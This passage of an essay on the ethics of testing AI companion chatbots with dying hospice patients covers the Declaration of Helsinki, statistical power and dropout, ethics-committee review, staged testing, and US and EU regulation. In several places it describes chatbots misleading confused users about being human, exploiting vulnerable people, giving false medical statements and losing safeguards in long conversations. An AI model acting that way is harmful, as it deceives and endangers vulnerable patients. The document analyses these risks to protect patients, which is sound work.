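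**Gradual ending.** The agent could talk to Arthur every other day, then twice a week, then not at all. This might suit a participant who is likely to live for many months and has time to find other company. But Arthur has three weeks left, so he could die halfway through a month-long schedule, having spent his last days with less and less company. It is also unclear whether a slow ending softens the loss or prolongs it, since sadness in the British trial rose as the end approached.

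A human visitor can do things that an agent can't, such as hold Arthur's hand or let him be useful. If the Canadian researchers are right that caring for someone else relieves loneliness, Arthur might get more from teaching a young volunteer how to reverse a double-decker bus than from sympathy. But a stranger who first visits on the day he loses the tablet is a poor replacement for the agent, and no volunteer will be there at three in the morning.

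The best plan for someone with weeks to live is to start the visits in the first week of the study and keep the agent available until they die. The team should budget for both before enrolling anyone. It should withdraw the agent gradually only from people who want to stop or whose outlook improves. It should also ask Arthur what he would prefer, since some patients will be glad to have the tablet taken away.

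If the agent turns out to be harmful, the team must withdraw it immediately, send a person to the patient the same day, and keep sending one for as long as the patient wants.

If the conversations have to end, he should be able to say goodbye but not be required to. In the British trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Few felt worse afterwards, though about one in six of those with the coldest version did. The agent's last words should be kind and true, so it can thank him for the conversations but shouldn't say it will miss him. If he has forgotten that Jean is a program, someone he knows should be with him when the voice stops and tell him the computer has been switched off, so he doesn't think a friend has stopped visiting.

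## Putting the participant's welfare before new knowledge

If the research team lets Arthur, the invented hospice patient, keep a voice agent after a study closes, it spends money and learns nothing. The team should do it anyway because of a central rule in the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki. The Declaration of Helsinki describes the main purpose of medical research as generating knowledge that will improve health, but adds that such purposes "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". Researchers also remain responsible for protecting participants who have consented.

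### Two readings of the rule

On a strict reading, the rule that a participant's welfare comes before new knowledge requires every study to benefit each participant, or at least leave them no worse off in any way. On a less strict reading, people may accept some risk or burden to help others, but the rule limits how much researchers may ask of them, however valuable the findings would be.

Suppose Arthur is willing to spend ten minutes answering questions that can help only future patients and will leave him a little tired. The absolute reading forbids this. The limited reading allows it if he freely agrees, but forbids the researchers to delay his morphine to keep him alert, even if he offers to wait.

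The rest of the Declaration fits the limited reading better. It permits a study only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants, which would make no sense if no objective could justify a burden. It also allows people who can't consent to join a study that won't benefit them, provided the risk and burden are minimal. Resneck (2024), who chaired the group that revised the text, takes the same view in the slides *The Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024*. The rule doesn't override the choices of people who, with free and informed consent, take risks for the good of others and expect little for themselves.

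*Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* (Różyńska, 2021) describes how the ethicists Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson tried five interpretations of the rule, rejected them all, and concluded that it was "a vacuous figure of speech". One interpretation, that research must not leave participants worse off, contradicts other paragraphs that allow studies with no benefit to them. Another, that researchers must treat participants with respect, repeats what other paragraphs already require.

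Różyńska replies that the rule has three functions. First, when another rule is ambiguous, people should choose the interpretation that best protects participants. Second, when a committee weighs risks against benefits, it should consider the effects on participants before anything else and explain in writing how it weighed them. Third, no study, however valuable, may expose people to risk without their consent if they are able to give it, or expose anyone to an unacceptable level of risk.

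The cap on risk is the best answer to the charge that the principle is empty, because weighing harms against benefits doesn't by itself limit how much a participant can be harmed. If a study might help a million people, that weighing could justify doing something terrible to one participant. But Różyńska leaves open where the cap should be and who should set it, so each committee has to decide for itself.

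For studies of conversational agents, a reasonable cap on harm would let a patient accept tiredness, boredom or sadness that he can end by stopping. It would not let researchers delay his care, leave him with a false belief about his illness, or cause lasting distress that they could have prevented. Researchers could learn a lot about attachment by switching off an AI companion without warning, or about trust by leaving a false diagnosis uncorrected for a day. A committee should refuse both experiments even if Arthur has agreed in advance.

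### Participants who won't live to benefit

Dying participants pose a problem for the absolute reading. A woman who joins an asthma study may use the improved treatment for decades, but a woman with six weeks to live will almost certainly die before anyone publishes the results. The study then takes some of her remaining time and benefits only other people. If welfare has absolute priority, even a short questionnaire breaks the rule, and research on dying would have to stop unless taking part was itself good for the patient.

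This objection would also count against healthy volunteers testing the safety of a new drug. They don't usually benefit from the results either, yet few people think their participation is wrong. The objection also holds only if a person's interests extend no further than their own health and comfort. Różyńska points out that people may have important reasons for joining a study, such as supporting others with the same disease or repaying the care they have received. If Arthur wants his last weeks to be useful to somebody, turning him away for his own good sets back one of his interests.

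However, a researcher could use this argument to excuse almost any burden by describing it as what the patient wanted, so the cap on risk has to apply to generous patients too. The argument also can't support including a patient who can no longer choose, which is why the Declaration has a stricter limit for people without capacity.

Time matters more for dying participants. If a patient has two good hours a day, a 40-minute session takes a third of them, a much larger share than it would take from a healthy volunteer's day. Ethics committees should therefore judge a study's burden by how much of the patient's remaining time it takes, as well as by how unpleasant it is.

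### Conflicts inside two research groups

Researchers face this conflict in small decisions that no committee sees. For *Navigating Ambiguity and Uncertainty in End-of-Life Care Research Practice*, the ethnographer Tom van Drimmelen spent 12 months with two end-of-life research groups in north-west Europe between November 2020 and February 2022. He observed 73 meetings in one group and 45 in the other, and interviewed researchers about what he had seen.

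He and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt. With uncertainty, researchers lack a fact, such as how many patients they can recruit. With moral ambiguity, they have to choose between values, and more information won't settle the matter. One of the most common examples was a conflict between rigorous research and care for the participant.

A doctoral researcher, whom the article calls Raisa, told her supervisor, Marianne, that some questions made patients cry immediately. Raisa had left a topic out of one interview because she didn't want to unsettle the patient. Marianne accepted this and said that only the interviewer could judge in the moment what was possible, and that they would sometimes have to go without an answer they badly wanted. She could offer only "tricks", such as leading up to a question slowly, making it less personal or framing it positively.

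An agent with a fixed list of questions can't use Raisa's discretion. Its developers can program some of Marianne's tricks, such as saying, "Some people worry about being a burden. Is that something you think about?" They should also let it drop a question, and shouldn't judge it mainly by how many patients complete the list, because that would reward it for pressing on. The software should record each question it drops and why. Otherwise, the researchers may conclude that few patients fear dying alone when the agent had stopped asking those who looked most afraid of the subject.

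Another team in the study had recruited too few patients for one part of an interview project. Marianne worried that a handful more would not be enough for sound conclusions. "If you interview three patients then you've got nothing," she said, and those three would have taken on the burden of an interview for no purpose. The team decided to keep recruiting but to drop that part of the project if it couldn't find more participants soon. This was sensible, though ideally a team would set the deadline before recruitment starts, when it has less invested in continuing.

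Including someone in a study to help them can also weaken the research. A woman asked to join a study that was struggling to recruit, but she already knew a lot about the intervention and could have biased the results. One researcher was open to including her. Another understood the wish to help her but doubted that they could justify it scientifically, and the researchers turned her away.

Refusing her didn't break the priority rule, which protects people from being used for research but doesn't entitle them to take part. The refusal may still have disappointed someone with little time left. A study of Arthur's agent could also have to refuse a patient who already talks to a chatbot for hours a day, because she can't show how newcomers react. The team could explain this to her, ask whether she would help test the design instead, and offer her the same volunteer visits as everyone else.

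Van Drimmelen observed researchers rather than patients, so his study shows how researchers perceive the burdens on patients but doesn't measure those burdens. Some researchers also said they reflected aloud more because he was there. One junior researcher felt she was bothering patients by asking for their time, then realised she was presuming to know their experience. One patient had "really enjoyed" taking part, mostly because it gave him a cigarette break. These episodes still show why a protocol can't replace judgement. In an AI study, a person rather than the software must have the authority to put a patient's welfare ahead of the data.

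### Why a weak study harms patients

Marianne's worry about three patients applies to any study that is too small to answer its question. The Declaration requires a design that is likely to produce reliable and valuable knowledge and avoid waste. If a study can't meet this requirement, even a mild burden on its participants is unjustified.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If patients' distress scores have a standard deviation of two points on a scale from 0 to 10, an agent that lowers average distress by one point has an effect of half a standard deviation.

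*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups. The number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. For an effect of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a more exact method gives 64. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

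With 20 people per group, the power falls to about 34%, so about two out of three such studies would miss a real improvement or a real increase in distress of this size. A company could then truthfully report "no significant difference in distress" for an agent that was upsetting people.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they report. With 20 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.5, a result can be significant only if it overestimates that effect. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) describes the same pattern in psychology and adds that significant results from small studies are more likely to be flukes. A hospice that relies on such a result might replace its volunteers' visits with an agent that is much less helpful than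 the study suggests.

Even a trial with 64 people per group may miss an uncommon harm. If an agent causes lasting harm to one user in 100, there is only a 47% chance that at least one of 64 users will experience it. A trial large enough to measure an average benefit therefore still needs careful follow-up of individual participants and all the evidence from earlier testing.

Committees shouldn't rely on a researcher's experience to judge a study's statistical power. *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research* (Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) reports that 89% of 214 research psychologists overestimated the power of designs meant to detect a small effect. Neither experience nor knowledge of the subject predicted who would make the mistake. The application should show the power calculation and explain why an effect of the size the study is designed to detect would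 matter to patients.

A small study can still be ethical if a few participants are enough to answer its question. A study of twelve patients can show that an AI system's voice is too quiet or that nurses take too long to answer its alerts. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilot studies to estimate recruitment, dropout and how much scores vary, not to test whether an intervention works. Concluding from a pilot that patients became less distressed goes beyond that purpose.

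A comparison group is usually worth the extra participants, because dying people's distress changes as their illness advances, whatever the agent does. A patient might feel worse because of a bad scan, or better because a nurse got his pain under control. Under favourable assumptions, a study comparing each patient before and after using the agent would need only 34 people to detect a change of half a standard deviation, but it could not separate the agent's effect from these other changes.

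### Patients who die or drop out

The team needs to measure the outcome for 64 people per group, so if it expects 40% to die or leave before it can do so, it has to enrol 107 per group (64 ÷ 0.6), or 214 in all. About 86 of them will take on some of the burden without contributing to the main result. The 15-bed hospice in the English interviews could not recruit that many people in a reasonable time, so several hospices would probably have to run the study together.

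Measuring the outcome sooner can let a trial enroll far fewer people. In the hypothetical six-month study in the section on capacity, 20% of the remaining participants died or lost capacity each month. At that rate, a two-group trial would need the following numbers of participants.

| Main outcome measured after | Share still able to take part | People to enrol in both groups | Enrolled but not measured |
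|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 160 | 32 |
| 2 months | 64% | 200 | 72 |
| 3 months | 51% | 250 | 122 |
| 6 months | 26% | 490 | 362 |

A one-month trial can't show the effects of six months of daily use, but it would answer the question that matters most to someone like Arthur, who doesn't have six months to live. The team could also offer the agent to the comparison group once it has measured the main outcome, because most of those patients would die before the whole trial finished.

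Real palliative care trials lose many participants. Oriani, Dunleavy and colleagues (2020), in *Are the MORECare guidelines on reporting of attrition in palliative care research*, found that 119 trials lost 29% on average, and that longer trials tended to lose more. By comparison, *Successful Strategies and Areas of Improvement* cites a British study in which 89% of patients in publicly funded trials provided usable outcome data. The median palliative trial had only 75 participants. If it lost 29% of them, about 27 would remain in each group, and its power to detect half a standard deviation would be a little over 40%. (Some of these trials were pilots that did not set out to detect an effect.)

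MORECare, a British project on methods for end-of-life research, advises researchers to expect high dropout, which doesn't necessarily mean that a trial was badly run. If hardly anyone drops out, the participants may not have been very ill. The reasons for leaving matter most, and MORECare sorts them into three classes.

| MORECare class | Average share of losses in 91 trials | How it might happen in an AI study |
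|---|---|---|
| Death | 31.6% | Arthur dies in the fifth week |
| Illness | 17.6% | He becomes too weak to talk |
| "At random", meaning other causes | 50.8% | He moves to another hospice, or leaves without giving a reason |

Sorting lost participants into classes helps because analysts need to interpret each kind of loss differently. They can try to estimate the missing score of a patient who moved away, but a distress score has no meaning for a patient who has died. Many deaths in both groups may reflect how ill the participants were, while a difference in deaths between the groups needs investigation.

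The third class is too broad for a study of conversational agents. A patient whose departure is labelled "at random", which implies a reason unrelated to the study, may have left because the agent frightened her. Suppose an agent badly upsets ten of its 100 users and all ten quit. If the other 90 are no more distressed than the comparison group, the trial will appear to show that the agent is harmless. Enrolling more people would not remove this bias, because the upset patients would keep leaving.

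Researchers should count withdrawals caused by the agent separately and report them for each group. At enrolment they can ask, "If you decide to stop, may we ask you why?" A patient may say no then, or decline to answer later. Researchers should also record refusals to start a session, since someone who doesn't answer the agent's calls for a week may have withdrawn without saying so.

### What an ethics committee should ask

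Most guidance on ethics review in palliative care predates modern chatbots. *MORECare research methods guidance development* (2013) reports a London workshop where 28 people, including researchers, service providers, policy makers and members of ethics committees, discussed how to conduct palliative care research ethically. They produced 16 recommendations, which experts then rated online, and the organisers refined nine of them after reading the experts' comments. Agreement was high on patients' participation in research and moderate to high on applications to ethics committees. The most disputed recommendations concerned obtaining and maintaining consent, which the later MORECare_Capacity statement addressed.

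The consensus supports letting dying patients take part, but it doesn't cover how a committee should examine software that composes its own sentences. Under the Declaration, committee members must together have the training to evaluate each type of research they review. A committee without anyone who understands language models should bring in an adviser. Before voting, its members should also talk to the agent for 15 minutes and try to make it say something it shouldn't.

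**Testing in stages.** The Declaration's preference for studying less vulnerable people first means that a hospice patient should not be the one to discover a fault that a simulated patient could have revealed. A plan for Arthur's agent might look like this:

| Who talks to the agent | What the team can learn | When it may move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, and staff playing patients | How often the agent makes medical claims or misses a call for help | It has made neither mistake in 3,000 conversations in a row |
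| Healthy volunteers over 70 | Whether people can hear it, follow it and interrupt it | Nearly everyone can stop it without help |
| Seriously ill outpatients who are not close to death, with staff in the room | How tiring it is, and whether distress continues the next day | Someone independent has read every transcript and found no lasting harm |
| A few hospice patients at a time, with a trained person nearby | Whether pain, drowsiness or confusion causes new failures | Help arrives on time and follow-up reveals no serious problem |
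| Hospice patients in a randomised trial | Whether the agent helps and whom it harms | The team has published the results |

The figures are suggestions, and a committee might reasonably choose others, but the team should set them before it has results to defend. Staged testing is slow, and the underlying model may be out of date by the time the agent reaches a hospice. The team should therefore automate the first stage so that it can be repeated within days, but should not skip it.

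**Burden.** The committee should ask how much time the whole study will take from each participant, because short sessions add up. Over eight weeks, daily five-minute sessions take 280 minutes. A weekly 20-minute questionnaire and a weekly ten-minute consent check add another 240. Arthur would spend eight hours and 40 minutes on the study, nearly half of it on procedures other than conversation. The committee should also ask for the reason behind each question, and the team shouldn't ask Arthur any question if it can't say how it will use the answer.

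The Declaration of Helsinki generally requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one. If trained hospice staff already hold serious illness conversations, patients in the agent group must still be able to have one with staff. A trial that replaced those conversations with software to get a cleaner comparison would put its result ahead of the patients' welfare.

**Stopping rules.** A distress protocol protects one patient during a session, so a study also needs a stopping rule to protect patients who haven't started yet. Under the Declaration, researchers must monitor risks throughout and reconsider a study when the risks outweigh the potential benefits. The committee should ask for numbers. For example, a team might accept lasting distress linked to the agent in 5% of patients but not in 20%, and check the rate after the first 20 patients.

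| Rule | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if 2 or more patients are affected | 26% | 93% |
| Pause if 3 or more patients are affected | 8% | 79% |

If participants' welfare takes priority, the first rule is better, because an unnecessary pause delays the study by a few weeks, whereas a missed problem could harm one in five of the patients who follow. A researcher who cares most about finishing on time will prefer the second rule. A single false statement about a diagnosis should pause the agent, since the same software may tell the next patient the same thing. During a pause, staff should visit anyone who has come to rely on the conversations.

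Monitors from outside the team that built the agent should help decide whether it has harmed someone. A small study may need only two, a palliative care clinician and a statistician, who can read the transcripts and stop the study. Neither should have a financial interest in the product. Where monitoring is required, the Declaration obliges researchers to report serious adverse events to the committee or to a separate safety monitoring body.

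**Model updates.** Researchers may not change a study's protocol without the committee's approval. For an AI agent, this rule should cover any new model version and any change to its instructions, voice or safety filter that could affect what patients hear. The application should name the exact version and confirm that the supplier can't replace it remotely. The committee can approve minor changes in advance, such as additions to the filter's list of blocked phrases, if the team repeats the simulated tests for each one.

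Some faults, like those in ED GOAL-AI, need fixing in the middle of a study. The team should switch the agent off for the affected patients, repair it, test it again and get approval before switching it back on. This may spoil the data, because participants will have used different versions, but the team must accept that loss. Keeping a known fault so that everyone receives the same treatment would clearly put knowledge before welfare.

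**Publication.** The Declaration requires researchers to register a study publicly before recruiting anyone and to make the results available even if they are negative or inconclusive. The Boston tablet trial shows that registration doesn't guarantee publication. A committee can ask for a publication date, the name of the person responsible for meeting it, and a contract that prevents the company from blocking publication. Participants are also entitled to hear the general results if they want to. Arthur won't be alive to read them, so the researcher should ask whether he would like someone else to have a copy.

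A study's report should include enough detail for the next team to avoid the same mistakes. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of experts, covers early clinical studies of AI systems that support decisions. Its checklist includes how people used the system, what errors occurred and whether anyone modified it during the study. A companion agent doesn't fit the guideline exactly, but the same details matter. A full report doesn't make a study ethical, so a committee should settle the stopping rules and safeguards before the study begins.

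## Safeguards for products that no ethics committee reviews

An ethics committee protects Arthur, the invented hospice patient with no visitors, only while someone is doing research on him. Suppose he goes home to his flat, a hospice nurse visits twice a week, and a chatbot reaches him as a product. Its maker could sell it as a medical device, sell it to his hospice, or put it in an app store. The software would make the same mistakes in each case, but different people would be responsible for catching them. In the United States, the three routes look roughly like this:

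| Route to Arthur | Who checks safety beforehand | What his consent means | Who hears about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Usually the FDA, which reviews the company's evidence for the use it claims | He accepts a treatment that a clinician has explained | His clinician and the company, which must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA |
| Tool his hospice buys | The hospice, often relying on what the seller tells it | Anything from a proper conversation to a line in his admission papers | His nurse, if he tells her, and the seller, if she passes it on |
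| App on his phone | The company | He taps "agree" on terms he probably hasn't read | The company, if he complains or its software notices, and otherwise perhaps nobody |

### The FDA and chatbots for mental health

The FDA regulates a product according to what its maker intends it to do. The definition in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers digital products meant to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a psychiatric condition. That includes a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but probably not one sold as company for Arthur, because neither loneliness nor dying is a psychiatric condition. A company may therefore be able to avoid FDA review by removing the word "depression" from its advertising.

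The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to advise on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Those are the tools Arthur is most likely to have. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA doesn't regulate most available AI mental health tools.

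So far, the FDA has also not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in September and found none.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in general, asking how it should assess risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this framework but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies submitted hundreds of comments. The discussion paper isn't binding, so the rules haven't changed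 yet.

The framework would be hard to apply to a companion chatbot. At three in the morning, Arthur's chatbot operates entirely on its own. A mistake about his old bus routes is harmless, but he might next ask whether he can take another morphine tablet. The FDA would have to rate the chatbot by the most dangerous subject it will discuss rather than its usual conversation.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

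If Arthur downloads the chatbot himself, his protection depends on where he lives. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of the 12 American states that regulate companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

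The two best-known laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), differ in ways that matter to Arthur.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots count | Those that respond like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Those designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
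| When adults must be told it is an AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | At the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a long one |
| Who can enforce the law | Anyone it injures, who can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |

New York's definition requires all three features, so the law may not cover a chatbot that asks Arthur how he feels only when he brings it up, even if he talks to it all day. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

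Arthur might become confused again and mistake the voice for his friend Jean. In California, the company doesn't owe him a notice if a reasonable person would have known that the voice was software. New York's reminders don't depend on that test, but they may not help him. As Thongbue Wongbandue's death showed, a confused person needs a truthful answer when he asks whether the chatbot is real. Washington State's law comes closest to requiring one, because from 2027 companies there must prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human. Several other states forbid such claims only when the user is a minor.

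If Arthur tells the chatbot that he wants to die, both laws require it to refer him to a crisis service. This could save his life if he plans to overdose that night. But the person who answers the hotline won't know that he has weeks to live or what medicines are in the flat, and neither law requires the company to contact his nurse. Nor does either law require it to get help in any other crisis during his illness. The chatbot could falsely tell him that his cancer has spread, fail to pass on a report of severe pain, or be withdrawn at two weeks' notice, as GPT-4o was, without breaching either state's crisis rule.

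Public reporting is equally narrow. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. If a chatbot refers Arthur to a hotline in February 2027, the state will learn of it in 2028, as part of a total that doesn't show what happened to him. He could sue in California if a violation injured him, but he would probably die before the case was heard. He couldn't sue under New York's companion law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

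An earlier version of California's bill, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have required regular outside audits and public summaries of the findings, but the final law dropped both requirements. California brought audits back in September 2026 with Adam's Law, but only to protect children. From July 2027, a company whose chatbot is open to children must also assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

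Arthur gets none of this extra protection at 78, although illness and morphine may make him easier to mislead than a healthy 17-year-old. General consumer law might still help him. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule that protects adults as well as children. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities, but only when every one of these conditions is met:

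- The person is vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the AI exploits this.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
- The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* discuss each condition. They don't bind courts or companies, as a Commission official acknowledged in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists other factors, including how severe and reversible the harm is, whether small effects add up, and how vulnerable the person was. The ban also allows "lawful persuasion", which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited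 AI Practices* summarises as persuasion by a system that works openly, supports free and informed consent and obeys other laws.

If Arthur lived in Dublin, he would qualify through his age and almost certainly through disability. If the chatbot detected that he was most frightened at night and used those hours to sell him a worthless cancer remedy, that would probably be illegal. Nobody would have to prove that the company intended it, because showing the effect is enough.

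Loneliness alone would not qualify him, because the Commission's guidelines treat it as something anyone can experience. Exploiting it might still break the Act's separate ban on manipulation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines' examples under that ban include chatbots that impersonate other people and chatbots that exploit a person's vulnerabilities to draw them into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities.

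The ban doesn't deal well with carelessness. A chatbot that wrongly tells Arthur he has a week to live has made a terrible mistake, but it hasn't necessarily exploited his age or illness. Harm from attachment would also be hard to prove. If he stays up until three every night talking to the chatbot and gets weaker, the company can say he was getting weaker anyway. The ban also doesn't require anyone to examine a companion app before he downloads it.

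### What AI companies' own policies cover

Companies' own rules for their models go further than the law in some respects. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should give basic safety information when a life is at risk and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. When people rely on Claude emotionally, it should support them while caring whether they have other support. The constitution also says that someone with a difficult diagnosis may want to discuss it without being told how likely treatment is to succeed, so Claude should gently find out what the person wants to know.

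In August 2025, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to professional help. The company did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which isolated people are likely to have. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has discouraged language that could increase a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

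These policies suit Arthur better than the state laws because they address attachment in adults and what a sick person wants to hear. But they describe intended behaviour, and only testing can show how often a model falls short of it. Neither document has a procedure for a user who is days from death, newly confused or in uncontrolled pain. A company can also rewrite its policy at any time.

### Guidance for hospices that buy AI

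A hospice that buys the chatbot can connect it to people who know Arthur, which an app store can't do. The hospice can also reject a bad product if it can recognise one. The National Alliance for Care at Home (2026), which represents American home care and hospice providers, told the US health department in February that small providers can't independently check sellers' data protection claims. It also warned that models trained mainly on hospital or clinic data may be unreliable for hospice patients.

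The Alliance asked for ways to compare how well products perform in home care and for clear rules on who is liable for errors. It wanted the government to stop AI systems from learning from patients' health information. It was also concerned that a device listening to a patient at home may record a neighbour who never agreed to it. The Alliance thought formal accreditation of AI might be premature, but wanted consistent criteria for judging products in the meantime.

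Its letter does not mention chatbots or AI companions, and it requests guidance from the government rather than giving hospices any. LeadingAge, an association that represents providers of services for older people, sent its own comments the same day. According to LAO's *LeadingAge Shares Principles, Ideas, and Cautions for Using AI in Clinical Care* (2026), the association wanted AI tools to be vetted, tested and transparent.

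Hospices can also use more general advice. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* summarises voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI. That guidance includes reporting safety events. *Navigating the AI Frontier*, the law firm AGG's advice to home health and hospice providers, recommends controls on sellers, procedures for informing patients and getting their consent, tests for bias, staff training and continuous monitoring. All of this would apply equally to a program that writes up nurses' notes, and it doesn't cover what a chatbot may say to a patient who asks whether dying hurts.

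For now, a hospice has to put such rules in its contract with the seller. The contract should name the exact version of the software, as an application to an ethics committee would, and require notice before any change. It should also specify how quickly alerts must reach a nurse and bar the seller from using conversations as training data. When a patient at any hospice using the product comes to harm, the seller should have to tell all the others, because each may otherwise discover the same fault separately.

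### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Arthur can at least switch off a chatbot, but patients cannot switch off the software an insurer uses to assess their care, and may not know it exists. In November 2023, customers and relatives sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar patients.

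The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The case is about recovery after illness or injury, not hospice care, but many of the people affected are old and very ill.

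The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened.

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | What the court has decided |
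|---|---|---|
| Whether software replaced doctors | Staff had to follow the program's criteria or risk losing their jobs | Nothing yet |
| Whether its estimates were wrong | Patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time | Nothing yet |
| Whether appeals were pointless | The company answered successful appeals with new denials, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process | If this is true, the plaintiffs didn't have to finish the appeals process before suing |
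| Which laws apply | The company broke its contracts and several state laws | Two contract claims can proceed, but federal Medicare law overrides the other five claims |

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A magistrate judge left that question for later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She ordered the company to hand over documents about how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that the program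 caused the increase or that the denials were wrong.

The 90% figure is the share of appeals that patients won, though people often mistakenly repeat it as the program's error rate. According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean patients appealed 20 and won 18, and nobody reviewed the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case 90% is too high for the whole group. But some patients with equally strong cases were probably too ill to appeal.

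The lawsuit also shows how slowly courts work compared with a serious illness. By the 2025 ruling, the plaintiffs already included the estates of three customers. In July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked to replace a fourth customer, William Hull, with the executors of his estate (Asp, 2026, *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*). A month later, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under the amended schedule, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

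The surviving claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians would decide on care. A specific written promise may therefore protect patients more than a general principle about human oversight. If Arthur's hospice tells him in writing that a nurse reads every alert within ten minutes, he or his estate has a specific commitment to hold the hospice to.

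### Whether companies should adopt research safeguards

Laws, company policies and hospice guidance all leave gaps that research safeguards could help fill. Three safeguards worth considering for products are independent review before release, monitoring afterwards, and reporting of harm.

Independent review matters because a company can profit from a patient's attachment. If Arthur talks to a companion for six hours a day, its maker may count him as a success. An outside reviewer has no financial reason to overlook his exhaustion. Adam's Law shows that California's legislators consider outside audits of chatbots practical, although the requirement covers only child protection and hasn't taken effect yet.

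Monitoring and reporting matter because a rare fault is very hard to notice at any one site. If a chatbot makes a false medical statement in one conversation in 1,000, a hospice with 15 patients who each talk to it once a day will have about one such statement every two months. Among 100,000 daily users, there would be about 100 a day. Only someone who collects reports from many places can recognise the pattern.

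Delay is the most serious drawback of requiring safeguards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Its members would gain from lighter rules, but its point about access is especially strong for dying people, because someone with two months to live would never benefit from a product delayed by three months.

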